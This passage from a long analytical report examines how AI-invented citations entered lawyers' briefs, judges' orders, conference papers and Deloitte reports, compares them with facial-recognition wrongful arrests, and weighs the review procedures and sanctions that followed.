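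In the other summary, a department lawyer broke policy by uploading confidential documents, including employees' medical information, to a public AI platform. Someone at the department, or perhaps its software, detected the first upload. Software can flag an upload as it happens, even if the lawyer has forgotten the policy or decided to ignore it. No similar check seems to have caught the false quotations before they reached the court.

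### Work that several people shared

In most of these cases, more than one lawyer had a chance to catch the error. The same was true at Morgan & Morgan, a large American personal injury firm. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers in *Wadsworth v. Walmart* for a filing that cited fake cases. Legal Tech Monitor (2025) reported that the judge fined the firm's Rudwin Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined a supervising lawyer and the local lawyer $1,000 each.

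Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a partner with 11 years' experience who put a ChatGPT-generated passage into a brief. She told the court that she knew other partners would review her work, and they did. The lead lawyer pointed out that only one of the brief's 58 cases was false. This appears to be the case in which lawyers for the Chicago Housing Authority, a public agency, cited a decision that did not exist. A judge ordered the firm, Goldberg Segalla, to pay $49,500 and the lawyer who signed to pay $10,000, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*.

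In *Lexos v. Overstock*, a federal case in Kansas, as many as five lawyers could have checked the citations, and the roles of four are on record. One wrote the two main filings. Another said he "never reviewed or looked at" them before they went to the court, in a statement quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026). The local lawyer read them in full but did not check the citations because none caught his attention. The most junior lawyer did not check them either. According to South Carolina Lawyers Weekly, the judge found that his supervisors neither expected nor told him to.

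Adding reviewers may not help. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 80% of bad citations and misses 20%. Two such reviewers working independently would miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But if each relies on the other and opens just a quarter of the sources, each catches 20%, and together they miss 64% (0.8 × 0.8), more than three times as many as the single careful reviewer.

### Deadlines

Some of these lawyers had very little time to review the filings. The local lawyer in *Lexos* received the drafts on the day they were due. In a Delaware federal case, a local lawyer also got the filing at the last minute. He still took responsibility, and the judge fined only his two colleagues, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Sullivan & Cromwell was preparing an emergency motion, which may have cut its review short.

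Lawyers also corrected their filings too hastily. The lawyers in *Lacey* took two hours to replace their brief and Rollo took a day, but both new versions still contained false law. A lawyer who has just learned of one invented case needs to recheck the whole document, but feels pressure to give the judge a better version right away.

Deadlines cannot be the whole explanation, though. The *Lacey* lawyers had a week to write ten pages. Dhillon made her decision in April, about two months after the boy's lawyers asked for a review, and the CPS took another five months to disclose her reasons. Nobody seems to have looked up *R v J* in that time.

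### Editing tools that changed the law

Lawyers also got into trouble when they used AI for tasks that seemed safer than research. An associate at the firm Buchalter used AI for "wordsmithing", and hallucinated cases appeared in a filing as a result, according to ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*. Rollo also used his tool partly to condense arguments.

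A language model asked to shorten a paragraph can also change what the paragraph claims about a case, or add a case to support it. A firm might reasonably restrict AI research but overlook this risk and allow AI editing, on the theory that editing only improves the wording. If a paralegal checks the citations on Monday and a partner has AI tighten the prose on Tuesday, the check doesn't cover the version that the court receives. None of the lawyers is known to have made exactly this mistake, but a firm could make it while following a policy that requires somebody to verify the citations before filing.

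### What the policies left open

"Trust nothing and verify everything" is sound advice, but it does not assign the work to anyone. Will's July order in *Leiske* is a better guide to what a usable procedure would have to settle. She ordered Rollo to explain who had entered the prompts and how the output had got into the brief. She also asked what instructions the paralegal had received, which databases the checkers had used, whether any lawyer had compared the text with the sources, and whether the paralegal's edits had made it into the final version. The last question covers the possibility that someone checks the text properly but the corrections are then lost.

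Glickman, an appeals judge, raised similar points in a concurring opinion about another brief with fabricated citations. According to ComplexDiscovery, he wanted to know who had drafted each section, who had verified its citations and how the firm had supervised the drafter. The firm had described its policy to the court but had not given it a copy.

The law firm Gordon Rees adopted a specific cite-checking policy only after one of its lawyers filed hallucinated cases in an Alabama bankruptcy. It also gave its lawyers more training, assigned colleagues to review her earlier filings and paid more than $55,000 of the other parties' legal fees. In November 2025 the judge reprimanded the lawyer but did not sanction the firm, according to ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees*. He listed the new policy among his reasons for finding that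 the firm had not acted in bad faith (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). The ruling gives firms a reason to write policies after an incident, but a judge who rules soon afterward cannot know whether the new policy works.

A more specific policy would not have solved everything. Sullivan & Cromwell had a separate citation review, and the CPS had a reviewing lawyer in the extradition case. In both cases someone seems to have done the review, but apparently without opening every source and comparing it with the text. Joe Patrice of Above the Law argues that nothing replaces having a junior lawyer print out the cases and check them line by line, and then having a more senior lawyer do it again. He admits that this is tedious for the lawyers and expensive for clients, which may be why reviews become less thorough than they were meant to be.

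### Firms that caught their errors

An opponent or a judge found the error in nearly every case where the finder is known. This is unsurprising, because court records leave out the errors that firms catch before filing.

A firm with very good review can still have a public failure. Suppose a large firm produces 1,000 AI-assisted briefs in a year and 17% of the drafts contain an invented citation, the lower figure from the earlier calculation. If reviewers fix 98% of those 170 drafts, three or four bad briefs still go out. One of them could make the news, while the public would not hear about the 166 or so that the reviewers fixed. Sullivan & Cromwell's review may have been that good, or it may have been weak for years.

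Lee, who keeps the British list, has said the known cases are perhaps the "tip of the iceberg", because many lower-court decisions are never published.

It is therefore risky to infer causes from what these cases have in common. Lawyers at firms that have never had an incident also share drafts, work to deadlines and use AI to polish their prose. To find out how much each factor matters, a researcher would need to compare firms that use AI to a similar extent but check their work differently, and count the errors the firms caught internally. There is stronger evidence that the missing check mattered. Wilner exposed the false authorities in *Lacey* within hours by looking them up on Westlaw, and the lawyers at either firm could have done the same before they filed.

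## How did invented material get into judges' own orders?

Some judges have also failed to look up the cases they relied on and have issued orders that contained invented material. Sometimes a judge's own staff had used AI for research or drafting. Other times the judge adopted a lawyer's proposed order that contained fabricated citations.

### Staff who used AI

On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit involving the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later the defendants' lawyers wrote to tell him his opinion contained many mistakes, and he withdrew it the day after he got their letter. Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, listed the mistakes in a letter to Neals that October. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that did not appear in the sources it cited. It also attributed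 quotations to court decisions that do not contain them, and said judges had allowed lawsuits to proceed when they had dismissed them.

On July 22, the same day those lawyers wrote, lawyers for the state of Mississippi complained about a temporary restraining order issued by another federal judge, Henry Wingate. Such an order is an emergency measure that lasts until a court can consider the matter properly. This one was against a new state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in public schools and colleges. It listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, as Arrington reported in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (2026). It also named two defendants whom nobody had sued, quoted four phrases that are not in the law, and relied on sworn statements from four people who do not appear in the record. It stated without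 evidence that three universities had already cancelled programs because of the law.

Wingate replaced the order the next day. When the state asked him to put the original back on the public record, he refused and blamed the problems on "clerical errors", according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. In a separate letter to Wingate, Grassley (2025) contrasted this with another of Wingate's cases, in which a magistrate judge had ordered a lawyer that September to explain under oath how nonexistent authorities had got into a brief.

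Both judges answered Grassley's questions in October. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, although both Neals and the law school prohibited it. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk, a lawyer who does research and drafting for a judge, had used Perplexity to compile public information from the case file. Each judge said that his chambers normally put every draft through several levels of review, but that his order was entered on the docket, the court's official record of the case, before any review took place.

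The two letters describe the skipped review in almost the same sentences. This suggests some shared drafting, so the letters are probably not fully independent accounts, though the judges may have had similar accidents. Neither letter explains how an early draft could be issued in the judge's name, or whether the judge had read it. Neals's draft was public for 22 days before the defendants objected, and his chambers apparently did not notice in that time that they had released the wrong document.

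### A ban and a second clerk

The judges chose different remedies. Neals had told his staff about the ban on generative AI only in conversation, and he has now put it in writing. He also said he had strengthened his review process but gave no details. Wingate did not mention a ban. He now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, and the final draft must include a Westlaw printout of each case it cites.

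Wingate's printout rule seems a better remedy than Neals's written ban. Neals's intern had already ignored two bans, and putting a ban in writing mainly removes the excuse of not having heard about it. A ban also does nothing to catch the errors of someone who breaks it. Its limits are unclear too. Neals exempted ordinary research tools with built-in AI, reasoning that nobody can avoid it, and both judges' citation-checking software includes some. The printout rule leaves visible evidence of whether someone did the work. Nobody can print a case that doesn't exist, so its printout would be missing from the stack.

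But printed cases would not have exposed most of the errors in Wingate's order. The second clerk would have to compare the draft with the case file to find the extra plaintiffs and missing witnesses, and with the text of the law to find the invented phrases. Both judges said the problem was caused by unreviewed drafts reaching the docket, yet neither letter describes anything that would physically stop this.

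### The corrected order was wrong too

Wingate's replacement order still cited a nonexistent case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly from the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states. According to Robinson (2026) in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, the news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned the citation in July 2025. Wingate's letter to Grassley three months later did not mention it.

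The explanation in that letter, that someone had posted the wrong draft, does not easily explain this error. The state's lawyers had already told Wingate that the first version was unreliable before he replaced it. Either his normal review missed an invented case in the new version, or his chambers skipped that review twice in four days. The hasty corrections in *Lacey* and *Leiske* had failed in much the same way.

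In August 2025 Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the lawsuit continues. He found the challenged parts of the law unconstitutionally vague, according to the Mississippi Free Press article *Mississippi’s ban on diversity programs in public schools will remain blocked*. The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi.

On October 22, 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to another judge. Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the opinion, called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least". The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional, but the state can enforce it again in the meantime. Robinson noted that the court did not impose on Wingate the kind of sanction that lawyers can face for fabricated citations.

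Taking a case away from a judge is rare, and Smith described it as an extraordinary power. Still, it is hard to tell how much AI contributed to the outcome. The invented parties and quotations were in the restraining order, and the court was reviewing the later injunction. Smith also thought that Wingate had misread Supreme Court decisions and bent the law to suit a policy agenda. Only one of the other two judges joined Smith's harshly worded opinion in full. The third, Catharina Haynes, agreed with the result but joined only the final paragraph.

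### Orders written by one side's lawyer

Trial judges often ask the winning side's lawyer to draft the order, which saves time when the judge has already decided and only needs the reasons written. The judge is supposed to read the draft, change it where necessary and sign it. If the draft contains fabricated citations and the judge does not check them, they become part of a court order even if nobody in the judge's chambers used an AI tool.

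In a Georgia divorce case, invented citations appear to have entered a judge's order through a lawyer's draft. Nimat Shahid had moved to Texas after separating from Sufyan Esaam, who notified her of the divorce by publishing a notice. The law allows this only after a serious effort to find the other person. Shahid asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that Esaam had not tried hard enough to find her. The court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent decisions. The order listed Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, as its preparer, and she had cited the same two decisions in an earlier filing.

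Shahid pointed out the fake cases on appeal. Lynch's brief did not address this, and 11 of its 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. One of the invented cases supported a request that Shahid pay Lynch's fees. On June 30, 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order in *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), told the trial court to hold a new hearing, and fined Lynch $2,500, the most the rules allowed. Watkins, writing for the court, suspected AI but made no finding about who or what had put the fake cases into the order. The court reviews legal errors and does not take evidence on disputed facts.

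Watkins discussed *Mata* and quoted a warning from Chief Justice John Roberts, whose 2023 annual report on the federal courts had mentioned lawyers citing nonexistent cases. So Roberts had described the problem to judges 18 months before Neals and Wingate issued their orders. State judges in Georgia now also had a ruling about it from their own appeals court.

Less than 11 weeks after *Shahid*, another Georgia trial judge signed an order with the same defect. Hannah Payne, who was serving life in prison plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, had asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, the prosecutor, wrote most of the September 2025 order denying her request. The order contained at least nine citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point.

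The Georgia Supreme Court asked Leslie about the cases at a hearing in March 2026. She said she did not believe they had been in her draft order, which had been revised. The justices replied that the same cases were in her briefs, and two days later they ordered a written explanation. Leslie then admitted she had used AI for the briefs and the draft order and had not verified the citations. She also identified 12 more bad citations in her trial court filings and withdrew nine authorities from her brief to the Supreme Court.

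In *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026), the Georgia Supreme Court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months, required extra training and vacated the order. The court also admonished the district attorney's office. Two justices dissented from the admonishment because the district attorney had apologized, disciplined Leslie and promised new procedures, and because she has to be able to trust her staff. The office said it would extend its internet and social media policies to cover AI.

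The Supreme Court told the trial court to write the new order without a draft from either side, which closes the second route, but only in this case. For other cases, Land "strongly" encouraged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully, bearing in mind that AI may have written them. *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution* described the ruling as a warning to the state's lawyers and trial judges in *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026).

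In both Georgia cases, the lawyer had cited fake authorities in a brief before they appeared in the order. A judge who looked up the cases in the brief would have found the problem before there was an order to sign. Judges may skip this step because they have too much to do. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that panelists at a Stanford conference in April 2026 described judges handling more than 100 cases on some mornings. One panelist, San Diego judge Yvonne Campos, said that a California appeals court had reprimanded a trial judge that March for signing an order without checking the parties' citations. In *Shahid* and *Payne*, by contrast, the appeals courts penalized only the lawyers, though Land noted that the ruling would not affect any proceedings before the state's commission on judicial conduct.

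### Why a false order does more harm than a false brief

A judge can reject a brief that relies on invented law, but an order that relies on it must be obeyed until that court or a higher one changes it. Shahid's divorce stood for about two more years after she asked to reopen it, and the order against Payne stood for eight months before a ruling cancelled it. The Supreme Court still had not considered whether Payne deserved a new trial, because it had spent its time on the citations.

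There are also fewer people to catch an error in an order. The other side and the judge can both check a brief, but once the judge has signed an order, usually only the losing side has a reason to check it. Grassley raised this in a speech reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*. The parties before Neals and Wingate had good lawyers and plenty of money, and Grassley feared that the truth might never have come out if they had been poor or had represented themselves. Many other orders could contain invented material that nobody has noticed.

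Appeals courts normally give trial judges the benefit of the doubt, which makes a hidden error harder to undo. Shahid had not supplied a transcript of her hearing, and without one a Georgia appeals court usually presumes that the trial judge followed the law and rejects the appeal. Watkins held that two fictitious cases in the order itself were enough to overcome that presumption. If Shahid had not spotted them, she would probably have lost.

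A trial court's order generally does not bind other courts, but lawyers cite such orders as examples, and a lawyer who finds an invented case in one has some reason to think the case exists. Neals and Wingate both said they removed the faulty orders from public view for this reason. They were particularly worried that people without lawyers might rely on the orders.

But removing an order also hides the evidence of its errors. Smith wrote that the Fifth Circuit was "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" that Mississippi's lawyers had attached a copy of Wingate's original to a later filing. The state had asked Wingate to restore the original, marked as superseded, which would have warned readers and kept the record intact. Neals did acknowledge the withdrawn opinion in a footnote to its replacement, though Grassley had complained that the new opinion never mentioned it. In the footnote, he wrote only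 that the court had issued a preliminary draft by accident, not that the draft contained false quotations or that anyone had used AI.

### Would the result have been the same anyway?

Lawyers and judges disagree about whether invented support makes a decision wrong. In *Payne*, the prosecution argued that withdrawing the bad citations did not affect "the correctness of the trial court's ruling", as quoted in Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case*. Wingate told Grassley that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm certain information, not an error in his core legal reasoning. Neals's replacement opinion reached the same result as the one he withdrew.

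This argument has some merit. A judge can be right for bad reasons, and the English High Court let the prosecution decision in *LYC* stand although it cited a fictitious case. But the people affected by an order need to know that the judge considered the law, and a fabricated citation is evidence that nobody did. At the hearing in *Fitch*, one judge asked whether the court could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. An appeals court would probably struggle to answer yes from the order alone. The Georgia courts avoided the question by sending both cases back for a fresh decision, which takes time but does not require anyone to guess what the trial judge would have done.

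### What the federal courts have told their own staff

The federal judiciary had set up a task force on AI earlier in 2025, and on July 31, nine days after the complaints about Neals and Wingate, it sent interim guidance to all federal judges and their staff. Conrad (2025), the director of the office that administers the federal courts, summarized the guidance for Grassley. It warns against letting AI decide cases and recommends extreme caution with new legal questions. It tells users to verify all AI output independently and reminds judges that they are accountable for work done with AI. It also suggests that they consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and that each court consider defining which tasks staff may use approved tools for.

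Conrad described these as general suggestions for use until the judiciary had something more permanent. Like the law firm policies, they do not specify who verifies the output or when, so a chambers that agreed with all of them could still docket an unreviewed draft. Conrad also said that his office did not systematically track cases in which judges had taken action over AI in court filings, so it could not easily tell whether things were improving.

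Grassley wanted formal rules and warned that Congress would step in if the courts did not fix the problem. He praised a New York judge's early response, which required lawyers to disclose their AI use and certify their filings. That requirement may be useful, but it would not have prevented the errors Grassley was investigating, because they came from judges' own staff.

### Ban it or teach it

Some judges thought Neals had overreacted. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) quotes Allison Goddard, a San Diego magistrate judge who trains other judges to use AI and sometimes has it write first drafts of orders. She would rather "run towards technology, not away from it". David Kemp of Rutgers Law School argues that interns should learn how to use AI and when not to.

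The main argument for judges using AI is speed, which matters to people waiting for a ruling. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, wrote 130 pages of findings in the traditional way and recorded how long it took. After releasing them, he had an AI tool draft findings for the same case. He believes the parties could have had an answer in two months instead of ten with such tools. But this was one case, and Rodriguez already knew it thoroughly when he looked at the AI's draft. A judge who had not written the findings first would need much longer to notice a false finding.

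The case for a ban is that an intern is poorly placed to recognize bad legal research, and that a judge can enforce a ban more easily than a rule to use AI carefully. Neals also presented his ban as temporary, until the judiciary adopts uniform rules. But more than 60% of federal judges have used AI in their work at least once, according to a law professor quoted by Saxena, and Goddard points out that many students arriving in chambers learned to write with it. Some of these students may assume AI is allowed unless told otherwise.

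The two failures of 2025 do not settle the argument, since one happened under a ban and the other in a chambers that apparently had none. Rodriguez compromises by letting his staff use AI if they clear each new tool with him first and check everything it produces in Westlaw or Lexis. That check would probably have exposed the fake quotations in Neals's opinion and the nonexistent *Cousins* case, if someone had done it before the orders went out.

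## Have other professions repeated their publicized AI errors too?

Well-known AI errors keep happening in professions other than law. Researchers still submit papers with invented references, one consulting firm delivered reports with the same fault to two governments, and American police have kept arresting the wrong people after facial recognition matches. Medicine has a longer history of publicized errors, but most of them did not involve AI. Some of the later AI errors were probably already under way when the first one made the news, so not every repeat means that someone ignored a warning.

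### Invented references in research papers

AI researchers presumably know better than most lawyers that language models invent sources. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells a reference-checking tool, reported on its scan of 4,841 papers accepted for the 2025 edition of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It listed 100 confirmed invented references in 51 papers, about 1% of those scanned. Fortune (2026) brought the finding to a wider audience, put the number of papers at 53 or more, and noted that each submission had at least three assigned reviewers.

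GPTZero's 1% figure may be too low, even though the company profits when people worry about fake references. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) found at least two likely invented references in roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from the same year GPTZero checked. They counted only nonexistent works and references with largely wrong author lists, not minor errors such as a wrong year. Some of their "likely" cases may be false alarms, while GPTZero published only 100 of the hundreds of cases it says it found.

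Invented references quickly became more common in research on language technology. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three conferences in the field, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. In 2024, 20 of 7,236 papers (0.28%) contained an invented reference. In 2025, 275 of 10,606 did (2.59%), including 154 of 4,167 (3.7%) at EMNLP, the last of the three that year. These are minimum figures because Sakai and colleagues checked only references that seemed to point to certain archives.

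Invented references have also become more common in academic papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched scholarly databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references always fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they counted only the increase in unmatched references over the rate before ChatGPT. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. It was 0.39% on arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, and 1.91% on SSRN, a similar site for social science, law and the humanities. They estimate that papers added in 2025 to the four archives they studied contained 146,932 invented references.

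A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University found a much lower rate in PubMed Central. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, that the rate was 56.9 invented references per 10,000 papers in early 2026, up from about 4 in 2023. Zhao and colleagues' rate works out to nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, based on their sample's average of 51 references per article. The two teams checked different things. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), Topaz's team verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number, the standard identifiers for articles, so it would have missed invented references that had neither. Zhao and colleagues' figure could be too high if authors now cite more real sources that the databases don't cover. Both teams found that the steep rise began in mid-2024.

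The invented references are spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few fraudulent ones. Zhao and colleagues found that most affected papers had a few unmatched references among many real ones, as one would expect if authors accepted some of a chatbot's suggestions without looking them up. Authors who had published little before 2023 were overrepresented, and larger teams had lower rates of unmatched references. Having more people on a paper may help, or inexperienced authors may just work alone more often.

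Topaz began his study after nearly publishing a fake reference. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked every citation because he knew such tools hallucinate. After several rounds of revision, a journal editor questioned a citation that the chatbot had added. The Buchalter associate's AI "wordsmithing" had gone wrong in much the same way.

Existing safeguards missed most of these errors. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references got past arXiv's moderators. They also tracked 2,241 biology preprints that were later published in journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. When Topaz's team did its audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had no correction or retraction.

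### What conferences and arXiv did about it

In December 2025 GPTZero reported 50 invented references in submissions under review for ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. ICLR (2026) later explained that its organizers had used software to look up every reference in the submissions. The software also flagged real works, such as foreign papers whose titles the authors had translated, so at least three people examined each flagged submission. The organizers rejected every submission with a confirmed invented reference. They rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for violations of all kinds, so at most 4% of submissions were rejected for invented references.

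The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the ACL conference, had a rule against citing nonexistent work, and during review in 2026 it rejected papers that broke the rule. Its final check still found more than 100 accepted papers with such citations. ACL rejected these too, and its executive decided that authors would have to resubmit them through the normal process. Sakai and colleagues had found only 32 affected papers among 3,086 in the main volumes of ACL 2025, but they had searched less broadly, so the true increase is uncertain. Authors may have drafted many of the 2026 papers before the NeurIPS story broke, though they could have fixed the references when they prepared their final versions.

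Researchers disagreed about how harsh to be. In the sarcastically titled blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica (2026) asked whether conferences should retract the affected papers or let the authors correct them. A correction seems fair if one bad reference slipped into sound work, but an author who didn't open a source may have been careless elsewhere too, and readers can't tell. NeurIPS (2026) now tells authors in its handbook that they are responsible for all their references and that invented ones violate its code of conduct.

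In May 2026 arXiv said it would suspend authors for a year if it found "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as a reference to a nonexistent paper. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). CERN Courier (2026) describes the ban as stricter enforcement of old rules, with help from a detection program and reader complaints.

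ICLR and ACL began blocking any paper with a confirmed invented reference, a more concrete change than a new policy. Russinovich and colleagues report that one scan costs $0.04 per paper, so checking all 4,841 NeurIPS papers would cost about $200, plus the time of the people who review the flags. But a check by the organizers does not show that authors have become more careful. That would require a fall in the share of new submissions with invented references. Zhao and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau, though their data end before these measures began.

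### Deloitte's reports

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, to review a welfare system that automatically penalizes jobseekers. The department published Deloitte's report on July 4, 2025. By August an outside reader had pointed out that it cited works that do not exist, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. In October Fortune (2025) identified the reader as Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, who had alerted the media. The report also contained a made-up quotation attributed to a federal court judgment.

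The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, seems to have learned of the problem from outsiders. In an email it has released, a deputy secretary passed on an enquiry about the references and asked Deloitte for a response and assurance by the end of the day. In October a corrected version of the report appeared on the department's website. In it, Deloitte disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a commercial service built on OpenAI's models, and said the changes did not affect the report's "substantive content, findings, and recommendations". Prosecutors made much the same argument about the withdrawn citations in *Payne*.

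Deloitte refunded a little over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive, so it kept more than three-quarters of the price. Experts told CFO Dive that the episode should be a wake-up call for corporate finance. Commentators had hoped *Mata* would be much the same for law.

A month later, in November, Fortune (2025) reported that a Deloitte report for a Canadian government also contained fabricated research. The Canadian report was probably finished before the Australian refund was publicized. If so, it shows that the first error was not a one-off, but is little evidence of whether Deloitte learned from the publicity. Deloitte had less excuse for missing the earlier warnings from law. *Mata* was already two years old when Deloitte delivered the Australian report, and the report's made-up court quotation was the same kind of error.

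### Arrests after facial recognition matches

Police use facial recognition software to compare a picture of a suspect with a database of photos and find the most similar faces. If the culprit is not in the database, any match will be wrong, however good the software is. An officer therefore has to find other evidence before treating the matched person as the culprit, much as a lawyer has to look up a case that a chatbot suggests.

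Detroit police skipped that step with Robert Williams. White (2024) reported for the Associated Press that his driver's license photo came up as a likely match for a man on a watch store's 2018 security video. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams at home in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for 30 hours, according to Metro Times. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which sued on his behalf in 2021, says in *Williams v. City of Detroit* that the city had no policy on facial recognition when it used the technology in his case, and that police there later made several more false arrests.

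Arrests like this have continued elsewhere. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) counts more than a dozen in recent years. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested a 50-year-old woman named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee. She spent six months in jail and is claiming $10 million from the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Her complaint alleges that North Dakota police treated the facial recognition match as enough for an arrest without corroborating it, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026). In a similar suit against police in Reno, Nevada, the city's liability may depend on how it trained its officers, according to Burt's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes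 down to training* (2026).

A Kentucky case resembles the failures at law firms with good policies. Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed he had not been at the bank. He alleges in his complaint that department policy already treated a face recognition match only as a lead. In November 2026 a federal judge let his suit against the detective proceed, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". No court has yet decided whether the detective did what Osorio alleges.

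### What Detroit agreed to

Detroit's police also wrote a policy after the Williams arrest. They told Michigan Public that it required three sign-offs and allowed officers to use a match only as a tip (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024). In June 2024 the city paid Williams $300,000 and accepted much more detailed terms, which are attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024).

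Detroit officers may now run a facial recognition search only when investigating violent crimes or serious home invasions, so a shoplifting case like the one against Williams would not qualify. Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on a match. Before making an arrest or asking for a warrant, the investigator needs independent evidence and written approval from two commanders. The form lists kinds of evidence to tick, such as a DNA hit or witness statements. In a report attached to any warrant request, the investigator must also describe the flaws in the photo and warn that a match is not an identification.

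The terms also forbid police from arresting someone based only on a match and a witness who picks that person out of a lineup. The witness's choice is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software chose the person for looking like the culprit, and a witness who saw the culprit may well choose the same face even if the person is innocent. Police must now have other reliable evidence against someone before they hold the lineup.

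Five people thus have to approve a match and the arrest that follows. This could fail in the same way as a brief that five lawyers were supposed to read. But the commanders have to ask what other evidence there is, which is a better question than whether two photos look alike. For four years Detroit may not weaken these protections, and Williams's side can take a breach to the court. An officer who violates the facial recognition policy faces dismissal.

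It is unclear how well Detroit has complied with the agreement. The city should have the records needed to find out, because the agreement required an audit of arrests that followed facial recognition leads between 2017 and August 2023, and weekly reports to the civilian police board on searches, leads and confirmed violations. A lack of new scandals would not prove compliance, since only a dozen or so wrongful arrests are known nationwide over several years, and one city could easily go a few years without another by luck.

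### Who notices, and who pays

The table compares the four professions, based on the cases above and the legal cases in earlier sections.

| | Who usually finds the error | How soon | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The opponent or the judge | Hours to months | The client and the other side, and the lawyer if sanctioned |
| Research | Outside auditors, or organizers who run a check | Before publication if someone checks, otherwise often never | Readers and later researchers, and authors whose papers are rejected |
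| Consulting | An outside expert, in the Australian case | A month or two after publication | The client, less any refund, and anyone affected by decisions based on the report |
| Policing | The arrested person | At once, but release can take months | The arrested person, and later the city's taxpayers |

The person who made the error is rarely the first to pay. Williams got his settlement more than four years after the arrest, and the city paid it. The Kentucky ruling could change this for one detective, because the judge also denied him the immunity that often protects officers from such suits.

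Law may look worse than the other professions partly because its errors are easier to see. Opposing lawyers have clients who will pay them to check citations, and judges often describe the fake cases in public orders. Peer reviewers don't have that incentive to check. A consulting client may never publish a report, and then someone like Rudge cannot read it. Someone who is wrongly arrested knows the police have the wrong suspect, but may not know that software suggested the name.

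Zhao and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in legal filings than in science because science has unusually good indexes and layers of review. That is doubtful for American case law, since Westlaw and CourtListener make a cited case about as easy to look up as a journal article, and the opposing side has a reason to check. The present counts don't show which field is worse, because Charlotin's database contains only errors that somebody noticed, while the estimate of 146,932 invented references also includes unnoticed ones. A random audit of briefs would allow a fair comparison.

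## Why do people who know of the risk still fail to check?

Lawyers who file documents containing AI errors usually have to explain themselves to a judge, so their reasons are on record. In September 2025, reporters at the technology news site 404 Media used Charlotin's database to obtain court records from dozens of cases where a lawyer had given a formal explanation or apology. *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* reports that lawyers most often blame their assistants.

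The table sorts 12 of these explanations by the reason each lawyer stressed most. The last row adds a Nebraska lawyer described in Kaste's (2026) NPR report, *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*.

| Main explanation | Lawyers | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know that AI invents cases | 3 | Lawyers in California and New York said they had been unaware of it, and one in South Carolina admitted to haste and a "naïve understanding of the technology" |
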